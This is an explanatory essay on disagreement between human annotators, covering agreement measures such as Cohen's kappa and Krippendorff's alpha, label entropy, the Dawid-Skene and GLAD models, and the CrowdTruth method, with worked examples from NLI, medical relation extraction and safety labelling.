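# Human disagreement in annotation: signal, noise, and what it says about rater competence

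## What does it mean for raters to disagree, and how is agreement measured?

Annotation means attaching labels to data, such as marking a sentence as a question, a photograph as a cat, or a chatbot's answer as helpful or harmful. Projects often give the same item to several raters (also called annotators, labelers or workers), and the raters often choose different labels. Some researchers treat these differences as mistakes that a majority vote removes. Others hold that many of them reflect real ambiguity in the item, or different but defensible standpoints. The choice between these views affects any conclusion about the raters, because someone who departs from the majority may have misread the item or may have found an equally defensible reading.

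### A task with three labels

In natural language inference (NLI), a rater reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". A rater who assumes that both sentences describe the same event will choose contradiction, a rater who allows for two boats will choose neutral, and neither has made a mistake. A rule could settle which label to use, but both available rules have odd results. If raters must always assume a single event, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment. If they must never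 assume it, almost the only contradictions left are between broad universal claims.

Bowman and colleagues tried to get round the problem with photographs when they built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the caption of a photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Having a single scene in mind removes most of the trouble over boats, but raters still disagree. For example, one pair has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Of its five labels, three are neutral, one is entailment and one is contradiction. Neutral is easy to defend, since the costume might not be a fairy costume.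 The contradiction vote looks like a slip, but we can't tell from the labels alone.

AI developers use labels like these in two main ways. They train a model by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels, and they test it by counting matches on items they have held back. SNLI is split for this purpose into 550,152 pairs for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. Labels can stay in use for years. *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses the SNLI development set to evaluate large language models nine years after the corpus appeared. Annotation also includes judging the output of AI systems. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, count choosing the better AI response to a prompt as an annotation task. A doubtful label pushes training towards a doubtful answer and, in testing, can cause a defensible answer to be counted as wrong.

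Both uses usually require one answer per item, the gold label. Some projects get it from an expert and others by vote. For about 57,000 SNLI pairs, Bowman and colleagues collected four labels in addition to the one the pair's author intended, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. The team marked pairs without a majority with a dash and left them out of training and evaluation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) applies the same rule to MultiNLI, a successor corpus that covers more kinds of writing and speech.

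By this rule, 98% of the SNLI pairs received a gold label, but that is weak evidence of consensus. With five votes and three labels, only a 2–2–1 split fails to produce a majority, and five people guessing at random would still produce a gold label about 63% of the time. The share of unanimous pairs, 58.3%, is a better indication of agreement. Roughly 40% of the pairs therefore have a gold label that at least one of the five raters did not choose. In standard use, a gold label from a 3–2 vote counts as much as one from a 5–0 vote.

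### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters choose the same label. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two raters sort 100 utterances from dialogues into statements and requests for information:

| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
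| **Rater B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two agree on 20 + 50 utterances, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of that would arise even if neither rater looked at the utterances. Rater A uses "statement" 30% of the time and rater B 40%, so two blind raters with those habits would both choose it on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of items. They would both choose "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.54. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most that was possible:

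kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean agreement below chance.

Cohen's formula is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, extends to more by counting the pairs of raters who agree on each item. Five raters make ten pairs, and on the umbrella item three of the ten agree. Fleiss' kappa for SNLI overall is 0.70, with contradiction highest at 0.77 and neutral lowest at 0.60. Bowman and colleagues call their overall rate of agreement "extremely high" and consider the kappa figures conservative, given their large and uneven pool of workers. But according to Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, computational linguists have mostly settled on 0.8 as the threshold for reliable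 labels, with somewhat lower values acceptable in some circumstances. That threshold is a convention rather than the result of a calculation.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label the same ten items 0 or 1. They differ on four, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all twenty, fourteen 0s and six 1s, will differ. That is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, which means that Meg and Owen did barely better than chance even though they agreed on six of the ten items.

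Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It also lets an analyst count some disagreements as worse than others, so that a 1 against a 5 on a rating scale weighs more than a 4 against a 5. However, the result then depends on that choice. For one small set of labels from four observers, Krippendorff obtains 0.743 when the labels are treated as names and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Alpha also estimates chance agreement slightly differently from kappa, since it pools everyone's labels while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's label frequencies separately. The difference rarely matters in practice, but it means James (2026) is wrong to state in *Counting on Consensus* that the two are equivalent for two raters with no missing labels. Meg and Owen's kappa, for example, is 0.091, slightly different from their alpha.

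### When one label dominates

A more serious complication arises when nearly all items belong to one category. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show this with real data in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two veterinary eye specialists judged from the left eye whether each of 60 dogs was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, almost always on "yes". Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the agreed cases were split evenly between "yes" and "no", and left the seven disagreements unchanged.

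| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Disagree | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real left eyes | 52 | 1 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Balanced version | 27 | 26 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The two rows have the same raw agreement and differ only in expected agreement. When both examiners choose "yes" most of the time, they would match on 86% of eyes even if they labelled without looking, so their agreement can exceed chance by at most 14 percentage points.

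Evaluations of AI systems show the same effect. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked annotations from a language-model pipeline and found nearly all of them correct. The experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha because skewed labels are common in safety evaluation.

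Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified, not an artefact. They take reliability to mean being able to tell the categories apart, and raters who apply the common label to everything will often agree without distinguishing anything. They show that when one label is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to the proportion of one rater's rare-label items that the other rater also gives that label. The results for the dogs roughly fit this, since at least one examiner said "no" on eight left eyes and both said it on only one. Artstein gives a more extreme example, in which 1% of the words in a text belong to passages that announce a new name for a gene, and two raters each mark 1% of the words but choose entirely different ones. They agree on 98% of the words, but no word is marked by both.

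Still, labels with a low kappa under heavy skew can be highly accurate overall, as Artstein and Poesio themselves note. A low kappa may also rest on very few cases, as with the dogs' 0.18, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.38. A popular remedy is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one. It is 0.77 for the left eyes, but it adds no information to raw agreement. If the rare label marks a harmful answer, the unadjusted kappa is the more important figure.

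### How divided is a single item?

Kappa and alpha summarise a whole dataset. For one item, the natural object is its label distribution, the share of raters who chose each label, and a common measure of its spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the labels that at least one rater chose, and p is each label's share. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If everyone chooses the same label, entropy is zero. If raters split 50/50, each half contributes 0.5 × 1, for a total of 1 bit. A 93/7 split gives 0.93 × 0.105 + 0.07 × 3.837, or about 0.37 bits. With three labels, the maximum is about 1.58 bits, and the umbrella item, at 60/20/20, has an entropy of about 1.37 bits.

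Five labels are too few to estimate entropy well. Imagine that in a large population readers would split 93/7 on some sentence pair. Five of them picked at random will be unanimous about 70% of the time, and the item will look perfectly clear. Now imagine that readers split 50/50 on the boats, between contradiction and neutral. Five raters must still produce a majority, because one of two labels has to receive at least three votes, and which label wins is a coin toss. The resulting gold label looks like any other in the file. (ChaosNLI, a later dataset with 100 labels per item, makes much finer estimates possible.)

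### Agreement without correctness

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Suppose five raters receive an NLI item with the premise that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The hypothesis is that the ball costs ten cents. All five read quickly and choose entailment. Raw agreement is perfect, the entropy of the labels is zero, and the same five might well give the same answer next month. But they are all wrong, because the ball costs five cents and the right label is contradiction.

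Real raters can agree on wrong labels for less contrived reasons. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and some described raters who judged a text's sentiment from keywords without reading it carefully. Two raters who use the same shortcut will tend to make the same mistakes. Several interviewees knew that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels but pursued it anyway because they felt outsiders would not accept their data without it.

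The usual defence of agreement is more modest: it is necessary for correct labels, though not sufficient. Artstein makes this argument, which is sound if each item has one correct label, as he says the written guidelines define or are meant to define. In that case, when raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But in the boat example, under guidelines that don't specify whether the two sentences describe the same event, two raters can disagree without either being wrong. Low agreement there would result from the item and the instructions, and would not be evidence against either rater's competence.

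A single coefficient can also hide where raters disagree. Artstein describes a study in which four raters scored the coherence of a computer character's replies to questions. Alpha was 0.786 overall, close to the conventional threshold, and 0.794 for replies that tried to answer the question. But it was 0.097 for replies that dodged the question, which made up about half the data. The raters could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent than direct ones, but could not reliably rank evasive replies against each other.

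This breakdown still doesn't show why the raters disagreed. They may have applied the scale carelessly to evasive replies, or the scale may have had no clear meaning for those replies. Kappa, alpha and entropy are all calculated from counts of labels, and careless raters, vague instructions and real differences of judgment can produce the same counts. Distinguishing a rater who misread an item from one who had good reason to read it differently therefore requires other evidence.

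## Why has disagreement been treated as error?

Many annotation tasks have one right answer per item. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to sort 100 pictures of "Greebles" by sex. Greebles are computer-generated creatures whose horns point up if male and down if female. The horns were easy to misjudge at 48 by 48 pixels. But the researchers knew each Greeble's sex because a program had drawn it, so when two workers disagreed, one of them was wrong.

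Machine learning has usually treated disagreement between annotators as error. According to Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, its standard textbooks assume a single true label per item, and practitioners have accordingly tried to minimise or correct any variation. The assumption is often true, and it is also convenient, because if disagreement comes from slips, collecting more labels and aggregating them will remove it.

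### How independent slips cancel

Suppose five raters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All five are right 16.8% of the time, exactly four 36.0%, and exactly three 30.9%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, which is better than any single rater. With eleven such raters, the majority is right 92% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes this effect and also its reverse. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

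The gain depends on the mistakes being unrelated. Suppose the same five raters average 70% because they are right 90% of the time on three-fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, where some feature misleads most people. A majority of five is now right only 72% of the time. Adding raters lowers accuracy towards 60%, because the majority of a large enough crowd gets every misleading item wrong.

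### Scoring raters without an answer key

Majority voting also gives every rater equal weight. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) points out that this assumes all raters are equally expert, which annotation projects have repeatedly found to be false. A project could weight raters by their accuracy if it had an answer key, but it would then have little need for raters.

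Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate accuracy without a key. Their problem was medical: several doctors take a patient's history, the histories differ, and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their model has three sets of unknowns:

- a hidden true label for each item
- the prevalence of each label, meaning how common it is among the true labels
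- a confusion matrix for each rater, which gives the probability that the rater chooses each label when the true label is, say, "harmful", and again when it is "safe"

If the prevalences and confusion matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label:

P(true label is k) ∝ prevalence of k × product over raters of P(rater's label, given that the truth is k)

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a two-category case in which two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2.

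| | If the truth is 1 | If the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rater 1 chooses 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Rater 2 chooses 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Rater 3 chooses 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability of category 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though it won the vote. This is because the first two raters often choose 1 for items that belong in 2, the third rarely chooses 2 for items that belong in 1, and category 2 is four times as common. The same formula handles a spammer who chooses category 1 nine times out of ten whatever the item, because that rater's row would contain 0.9 twice and cancel out.

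In practice the confusion matrices are unknown too. Dawid and Skene therefore guess the true labels, use the guesses to estimate the matrices, use the matrices to improve the guesses, and repeat until the estimates settle. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which they call "slow but sure".

In this example, three raters have marked ten chatbot answers harmful or safe. The last three columns give the estimated probability that an answer is harmful.

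| Answers | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–7 | safe | safe | safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–10 | safe | safe | harmful | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.006 |

The starting guess is each answer's share of "harmful" votes. Adding these up gives 4 + 3 × ⅓ = 5 harmful answers and 5 safe ones, so each label has a prevalence of 0.5. Raters A and B each marked four of the five harmful answers as harmful and none of the safe ones. Rater C marked all five harmful answers as harmful, but also two of the five safe ones (three answers that each count as two-thirds safe), a false alarm rate of 40%.

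These estimates then go into Bayes' rule. For answer 8, "harmful" gets 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02, and "safe" gets 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.20. The probability of "harmful" drops from 33% to 9%. In the second round, answers 8–10 count as mostly safe, so C's false alarm rate goes up to 48%, and that pushes the probability of "harmful" down to 0.6%. The process ends with A and B scored as perfect and C scored as wrong on half of the safe answers. (Software normally adds a small fraction to each count so that no estimate is exactly 0 or 1.)

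Paun and colleagues compared Dawid and Skene's model with majority voting on four datasets with gold labels. On 800 items from textual entailment, a forerunner of NLI, the model's accuracy was 92%, against 90% for majority voting. On data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players classify references in a text, it was 94% against 88%. There was essentially no difference on the other two datasets. Phrase Detectives had many weak players and some self-confessed spammers, and unequal weights should help most in such a group. One spammer gave almost every item the most common label. A player who does this can have passable raw accuracy, but the habit is obvious in the confusion matrix.

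*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a steadier advantage of six to seven percentage points over majority voting. But its raters were simulated to vote independently, so the result mainly confirms that the model works when its assumptions hold.

### Adding item difficulty

A confusion matrix describes a rater as equally error-prone on every item with the same true label. Whitehill and colleagues dropped that restriction in GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. For items with two possible labels, the probability that rater i labels item j correctly is

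P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

Here α is the rater's ability. It is zero for someone who can't tell the categories apart and negative for someone who tends to reverse them. β is always positive, and a low β means a hard item. A few values show how the two combine:

| | Easy item (β = 2) | Hard item (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Able rater (α = 2) | 98% | 55% |
| Weak rater (α = 0.5) | 73% | 51% |

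GLAD estimates α, β and the true labels by the same kind of alternation. Its labels for the Greebles were more accurate than the majority vote for every number of raters tested, from two to eight. In a harder test, 20 workers sorted 160 photographs of smiles into spontaneous ("Duchenne") and social ones. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, and majority voting matched them on 72%. Calling every smile social would have matched them on 64%.

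Whitehill and colleagues also ran a simulation with 50 raters and 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for the majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but the numbers must be reversed. Good raters were right 95% of the time even on hard images, so a majority made up of them would almost never be wrong, whereas 25 bad raters to each good one gives roughly the reported error for voting. The simulation therefore shows how much modelling difficulty can reduce errors when a few experts are outnumbered by raters who are close to guessing. In Paun and colleagues' tests on the entailment items, a related model with both ability and difficulty reached 93% accuracy, no better than a version of Dawid and Skene's model without difficulty.

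### One true label and independent errors

Both models assume that each item has exactly one true label. They also assume that, once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistake tells you nothing about another's. (In GLAD, difficulty is fixed too.)

The second assumption makes it possible to do without an answer key. With two labels and two raters, the data consist of three free proportions, since the shares of the four possible vote patterns must add up to one. The model has five unknowns (the prevalence of one label, plus two error rates per rater), so many solutions fit equally well. With three raters, there are seven free proportions and seven unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three or more informative raters are enough if their errors are independent given the truth. Even then, a mirror-image solution in which every rater reverses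 every label fits just as well, and ruling it out takes extra information, such as a few known answers, or the presumption that most raters are trying to answer correctly.

Real errors are often not independent. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project on marking names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. The model counts each of these misses as independent evidence that there is no name. It would do the same with the shared errors of the raters in the previous section who judged sentiment from keywords, and it would score a careful reader who disagreed with them as unreliable.

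Assuming that raters err independently also makes the results look very certain, because each additional vote multiplies the odds. Suppose 20 raters, each 70% accurate, split 14–6 on an item whose two labels are equally common. The odds in favour of the majority label are (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880 to 1. But you would expect the same split if 70% of people read the item one way, 30% read it another, and nobody made a mistake.

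### When an item has two valid readings

Suppose that answers 8–10 in the example of the ten chatbot answers give accurate doses for a prescription drug. A and B asked whether the answer would harm the patient who requested it, while C asked whether it could harm anyone who might read it. If the instructions don't specify which question to ask, both readings are defensible. But the labels are unchanged, so C is still estimated to be wrong on half of the safe answers.

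If two more raters, D and E, read the instructions as C does, answers 8–10 have a 3–2 majority for "harmful", and after a few rounds the model gives that label a probability close to 1. It then scores C, D and E as perfect, and A and B as missing three of the seven harmful answers. A and B gave the same labels as before, but their scores fell because they are now in the minority.

GLAD reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. If it gives answers 8–10 a low β, a mismatch there carries only a small penalty, because under the model even able raters miss such items nearly half the time. But Whitehill and colleagues define a maximally ambiguous image as one on which the best rater has a 50% chance of being *correct*. This treats ambiguity as extreme difficulty in finding the one right answer, so the model cannot represent an item on which both answers are right. CrowdTruth, a later approach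 that treats disagreement as information, tries to avoid the penalty by giving unclear items less weight in its worker scores.

The effect also appears in real safety labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied the Dawid and Skene model to the two DICES datasets, in which raters judged content safe or unsafe. The smaller dataset has over 100 raters per item and the larger around 60 to 70. Given 3 to 20 sampled labels per item, the model gave one label a probability above 0.99 on 92% of items in the larger dataset and 98% in the smaller. It also estimated that raters recognised a truly safe item only 50–61% of the time, against 78–83% for an unsafe one. Kohli concludes that the model treats legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

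The Dawid and Skene model clearly loses information about disagreement. With ten labels per item in the larger dataset, the entropy of the simple vote shares correlated at 0.71 with the entropy of the full panel's labels, while the entropy of the model's output correlated at 0.30. Kohli concedes that using the full panel's distribution as the target penalises the model for doing what it was designed to do, and the comparison can't show that the raw shares are correct or that the disagreement was legitimate. Some of the "safe" votes may have been careless, and the model would give much the same scores whether they were or not.

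### Disagreement with a pattern

Researchers who accepted that each item has a single true label warned in the 2000s that not all disagreement is random noise. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels in different ways and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels, which are all a real project would have, and the true ones.

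When the simulated raters made random mistakes, the network performed well even at low kappa. Its accuracy was higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent errors were errors in the test labels. This is good evidence for the error view, but only for random mistakes. When the raters instead overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels had the same bias, so measured accuracy could exceed real accuracy. This inflation appeared only at kappas below about 0.55 when the link between the data and the true labels was strong, but it could appear even above the conventional threshold of 0.8 when the link was weak.

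Reidsma and Carletta think raters can realistically be expected to overuse some labels. Someone labelling dialogue, for example, may habitually hear "yeah" as agreement when the speaker only means "I'm listening". They advise researchers to spend less effort on the overall agreement coefficient and more on looking for patterns in the disagreement. One check is to test whether two raters' labels are correlated on the items where they differ. A correlation means that the disagreement has structure, though the absence of one doesn't prove that it is random.

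Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, attribute disagreement to the items. In their model, raters always agree on easy items and label hard ones at random, possibly with different probabilities for each rater. Raters therefore agree on some hard items by chance, which makes those items look easy. Suppose two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use two labels equally often, for a kappa of 0.8. The 100 disagreements suggest that about 100 of the agreed items are also hard, so roughly 11% of the agreed labels are arbitrary, with a 95% upper limit of 13.8%. To bring that limit down to 5%, the raters could disagree on only 33 items.

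Adding raters helps a great deal here, because five raters who guess at random rarely all agree. If five raters are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa is only about 0.64, but those 660 labels meet the 5% limit. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend building test sets only from items the raters agree on, because they argue that the correct label of a hard item cannot be determined under current theory. They would keep the hard items for linguists to study.

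They support the coin-flip assumption with an earlier study of metaphor, in which raters who reviewed their work after four to eight weeks withdrew some of their own labels. Those raters were inconsistent on retest, so a coin flip is a fair first approximation of their behavior. It fits the boat example less well, because someone who always assumes that two sentences describe the same event would choose contradiction again a month later. The model can represent this person with a coin that always lands the same way, but the label still counts as noise.

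In a companion paper, *Learning with Annotation Noise* (2009), Beigman and Beigman Klebanov examine how hard items affect training. Slips are scattered, but hard items probably resemble one another, so their arbitrary labels can make a classifier mislabel clear items that are similar to them. In the worst case they construct for the voted perceptron, a learning algorithm then popular in the field, the share of clear items it gets wrong does not shrink as the dataset grows. They prove this for a simplified version of the algorithm and don't estimate how often real data are so unfavourable. They suggest removing hard items from training data too.

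### Label cleaning today

Dawid and Skene's model is still in regular use. *VGGSounder* (2025), an audio-visual test set for AI models, used it to merge crowd labels and give less weight to unreliable workers. The project fixed the answers for a trusted subset with five labels per item, based each worker's initial confusion matrix on their errors on that subset, and set the model to treat its in-house experts as reliable from the start. It also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each possible label for the sound or the picture, so two workers who noticed different things in the same clip did not have to contradict each other.

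Raters are now often programs. According to *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026), weak-supervision systems combine hand-written labelling rules using Dawid and Skene's model, adapted to sources that often abstain. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the same model to researchers who use several language models to label the same texts and suspect that each has its own bias. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two language-model classifiers. Labels from only two classifiers are not enough to determine the correct answers, so the study starts the estimation from 400 human gold labels. It also assumes that the two classifiers err independently, which is doubtful if they were trained on similar text.

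A trusted subset with gold labels helps when most raters are wrong. But when an item has several defensible readings, whoever set its gold label has already picked one, and raters who prefer another are given less weight from the first round. Other projects clean labels by collecting more votes on doubtful items. Gruber and colleagues note that this work accepts that raters make mistakes and that some items are harder than others, but still treats disagreement as error.

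## How does CrowdTruth turn disagreement into information?

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty built CrowdTruth, a method that scores how clearly a crowd of raters sees each possible label in an item. Unlike Dawid and Skene's model, it doesn't assume that each item has one hidden true label, so several labels can score well if the item is ambiguous. Aroyo and Welty (2015) present it as a replacement for the gold label in *Truth Is a Lie*.

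CrowdTruth grew out of medical relation extraction, which IBM needed to adapt its question-answering system Watson to medicine. A rater sees a sentence with two marked terms and chooses the relation the sentence expresses between them, such as "treats", "causes" or "side effect". *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard* (Aroyo and Welty, 2013) reports that an earlier version of the task, for experts, took eight months to set up and needed ten pages of instructions for five relations to get agreement (kappa) above 0.60. Aroyo and Welty began to worry that the push for agreement was making the task artificial.

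Two sentences about antibiotics and typhus illustrate CrowdTruth's view that disagreement carries information. For "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus", every rater chose "treats" as the relation between the two terms. The other sentence says that antibiotics were scarce in World War II, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A reader may infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not matter, but a more literal reader will find no clear relation because the sentence never states one. Raters disagreed about this sentence, and the amount of disagreement is a fair measure of how much worse an example of "treats" it is than the first.

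### The seven myths

Aroyo and Welty list seven beliefs about annotation that they consider myths, each with some basis in fact:

1. Every item has one correct interpretation.
2. Disagreement between raters is bad.
3. Detailed guidelines help.
4. One rater per item is enough.
5. Experts give better labels.
6. All items are equally good examples.
7. Labels stay valid once collected.

The first belief supports most of the others, because if each item has one correct label, a single good expert with precise instructions should be enough. The seventh is about time, which Aroyo and Welty had only begun to study. Their example is a sentence about Osama bin Laden funding fighters against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. They expect that raters would have labelled him a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001.

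They dispute the third belief, arguing that stricter guidelines raise agreement without raising quality. They cite the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital." Under the 2002 guidelines for ACE, an American programme on extracting information from text, raters must assume that geographic relations are static and therefore mark Lewinsky as located in the capital. On one clear reading, she has just left it, so raters who follow the rule will agree with each other but, on that reading, all be wrong.

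The example proves that a rule can produce agreement on a bad label, but not that precise rules usually do. Aroyo and Welty support the general claim with examples, not with a measured comparison of short and long guidelines, and one of their own pilot results goes the other way. Crowd workers at first used "diagnoses" differently from the experts, because the medical definition (a drug or test that confirms a disease) is narrower than the everyday one. When the instructions gained a short definition and an example of each relation, the crowd's labels came into line with the experts'. Some of the earlier disagreement was therefore a misunderstanding that better instructions removed. (Instructions can also prescribe one reading on purpose, which a later section discusses.)

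### Sentence, relation and rater

Aroyo and Welty separate the possible causes of disagreement using a triangle from *The Meaning of Meaning*, a 1923 book by Charles Ogden and I. A. Richards. Its corners are a sign, the thing it refers to (the referent) and the person who interprets it. In relation extraction, the sign is the sentence, the possible referents are the medical relations, and the interpreter is the rater.

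A problem at any corner of the triangle can make raters disagree. The sentence can be unclear, as in the DDT example. The relations can also be hard to tell apart. One sentence reports that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of fibrosis, and raters split between "causes" and "side effect". The official definition of "causes" requires strict, sufficient causality, while "side effect" requires only a possibility, but Aroyo and Welty found that even experts could not tell which of the two a sentence expressed. Finally, the rater may be careless or have misunderstood the task.

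A single disagreement doesn't show whether the sentence, the relation or the rater caused it, but a pattern of disagreements may. An unclear sentence should divide most of the people who read it. An unclear relation should cause disagreement in many sentences, and a careless rater should disagree with others on nearly everything. Checking for these patterns requires many raters per sentence and several sentences per rater, so CrowdTruth needs far more labels than the usual one to five per item.

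### From votes to a clarity score

The first version of the method turns each rater's answer into a vector, a list of numbers with a 1 for each option the rater ticked and a 0 for each of the rest. There are 14 options (12 relations, "none" and "other"), and raters may tick more than one. Adding up the raters' vectors gives the sentence vector, which lists the number of votes for each option.

The sentence-relation score is the cosine of the angle between the sentence vector and an imaginary vector in which only that relation has votes. This simplifies to

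score(relation) = votes for the relation / √(sum of the squared votes for all options)

Aroyo and Welty list the vote counts for 20 sentences. In sentence 735, all 13 votes went to "symptom", so its score is 13/√169 = 1. The votes for sentence 745 were spread over five relations, with counts of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so its score is 5/√(25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 5/√55, or about 0.67.

| Sentence 745 | Causes | Side effect | Manifestation | Symptom | Associated with |
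|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of votes | 33% | 27% | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

A sentence's clarity is its highest score, so sentence 735 has a clarity of 1 and sentence 745 a clarity of about 0.67. Clearer sentences count for more in both training and testing a classifier, so a mistake on an unclear sentence lowers its test score less.

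Aroyo and Welty treat the sentence-relation score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation. This is hard to justify because the score is a cosine, which depends on how the other votes are distributed. If five of ten raters choose "treats" and the other five choose "prevents", "treats" scores 0.71. If the other five each choose a different relation, "treats" scores 0.91, although the same number of raters chose it. With 14 options, clarity can't fall below 0.27, however confused the raters are.

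The sum also discards who voted for what. If all ten raters tick both "treats" and "prevents" because the sentence plainly describes a drug that does both, the votes are 10 and 10, and clarity is 0.71. That is the same clarity as for the 5–5 split, even though these raters agree completely and those were evenly divided.

### Scoring workers, sentences and labels together

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, revised the method so that a bad worker does not make a sentence look ambiguous, and an ambiguous sentence does not make a good worker look bad. Version 2.0 calculates three kinds of quality score, all between 0 and 1:

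- A sentence's quality is the average cosine between its workers' vectors, taken two workers at a time. Pairs of good workers count for more.
- A worker's quality is the product of two averages: agreement with each of the other workers, and agreement with the combined votes of all the others. Good sentences count for more in both.
- A label's quality is the probability that when one worker chooses it for a sentence, another does too, again with more weight for good workers and good sentences.

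Because each score depends on the other two, the calculation starts with every score at 1, recalculates them all, and repeats until they stop changing, much as Dawid and Skene's does. A final score for each label on each sentence is the share of workers who chose it, weighted by worker quality.

Comparing workers in pairs distinguishes the two crowds. If all ten workers tick both relations, every pair matches and the sentence's quality is 1. If five tick one relation and five tick the other, 20 of the 45 pairs match, so the first estimate of the sentence's quality is 0.44.

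### The competent dissenter

Both versions of CrowdTruth measure workers' agreement rather than their correctness, with some allowance for hard sentences. Version 1.0 drops the least clear sentences before it scores workers, and labels workers low quality only if they regularly disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. Version 2.0 keeps all the sentences but gives the unclear ones less weight.

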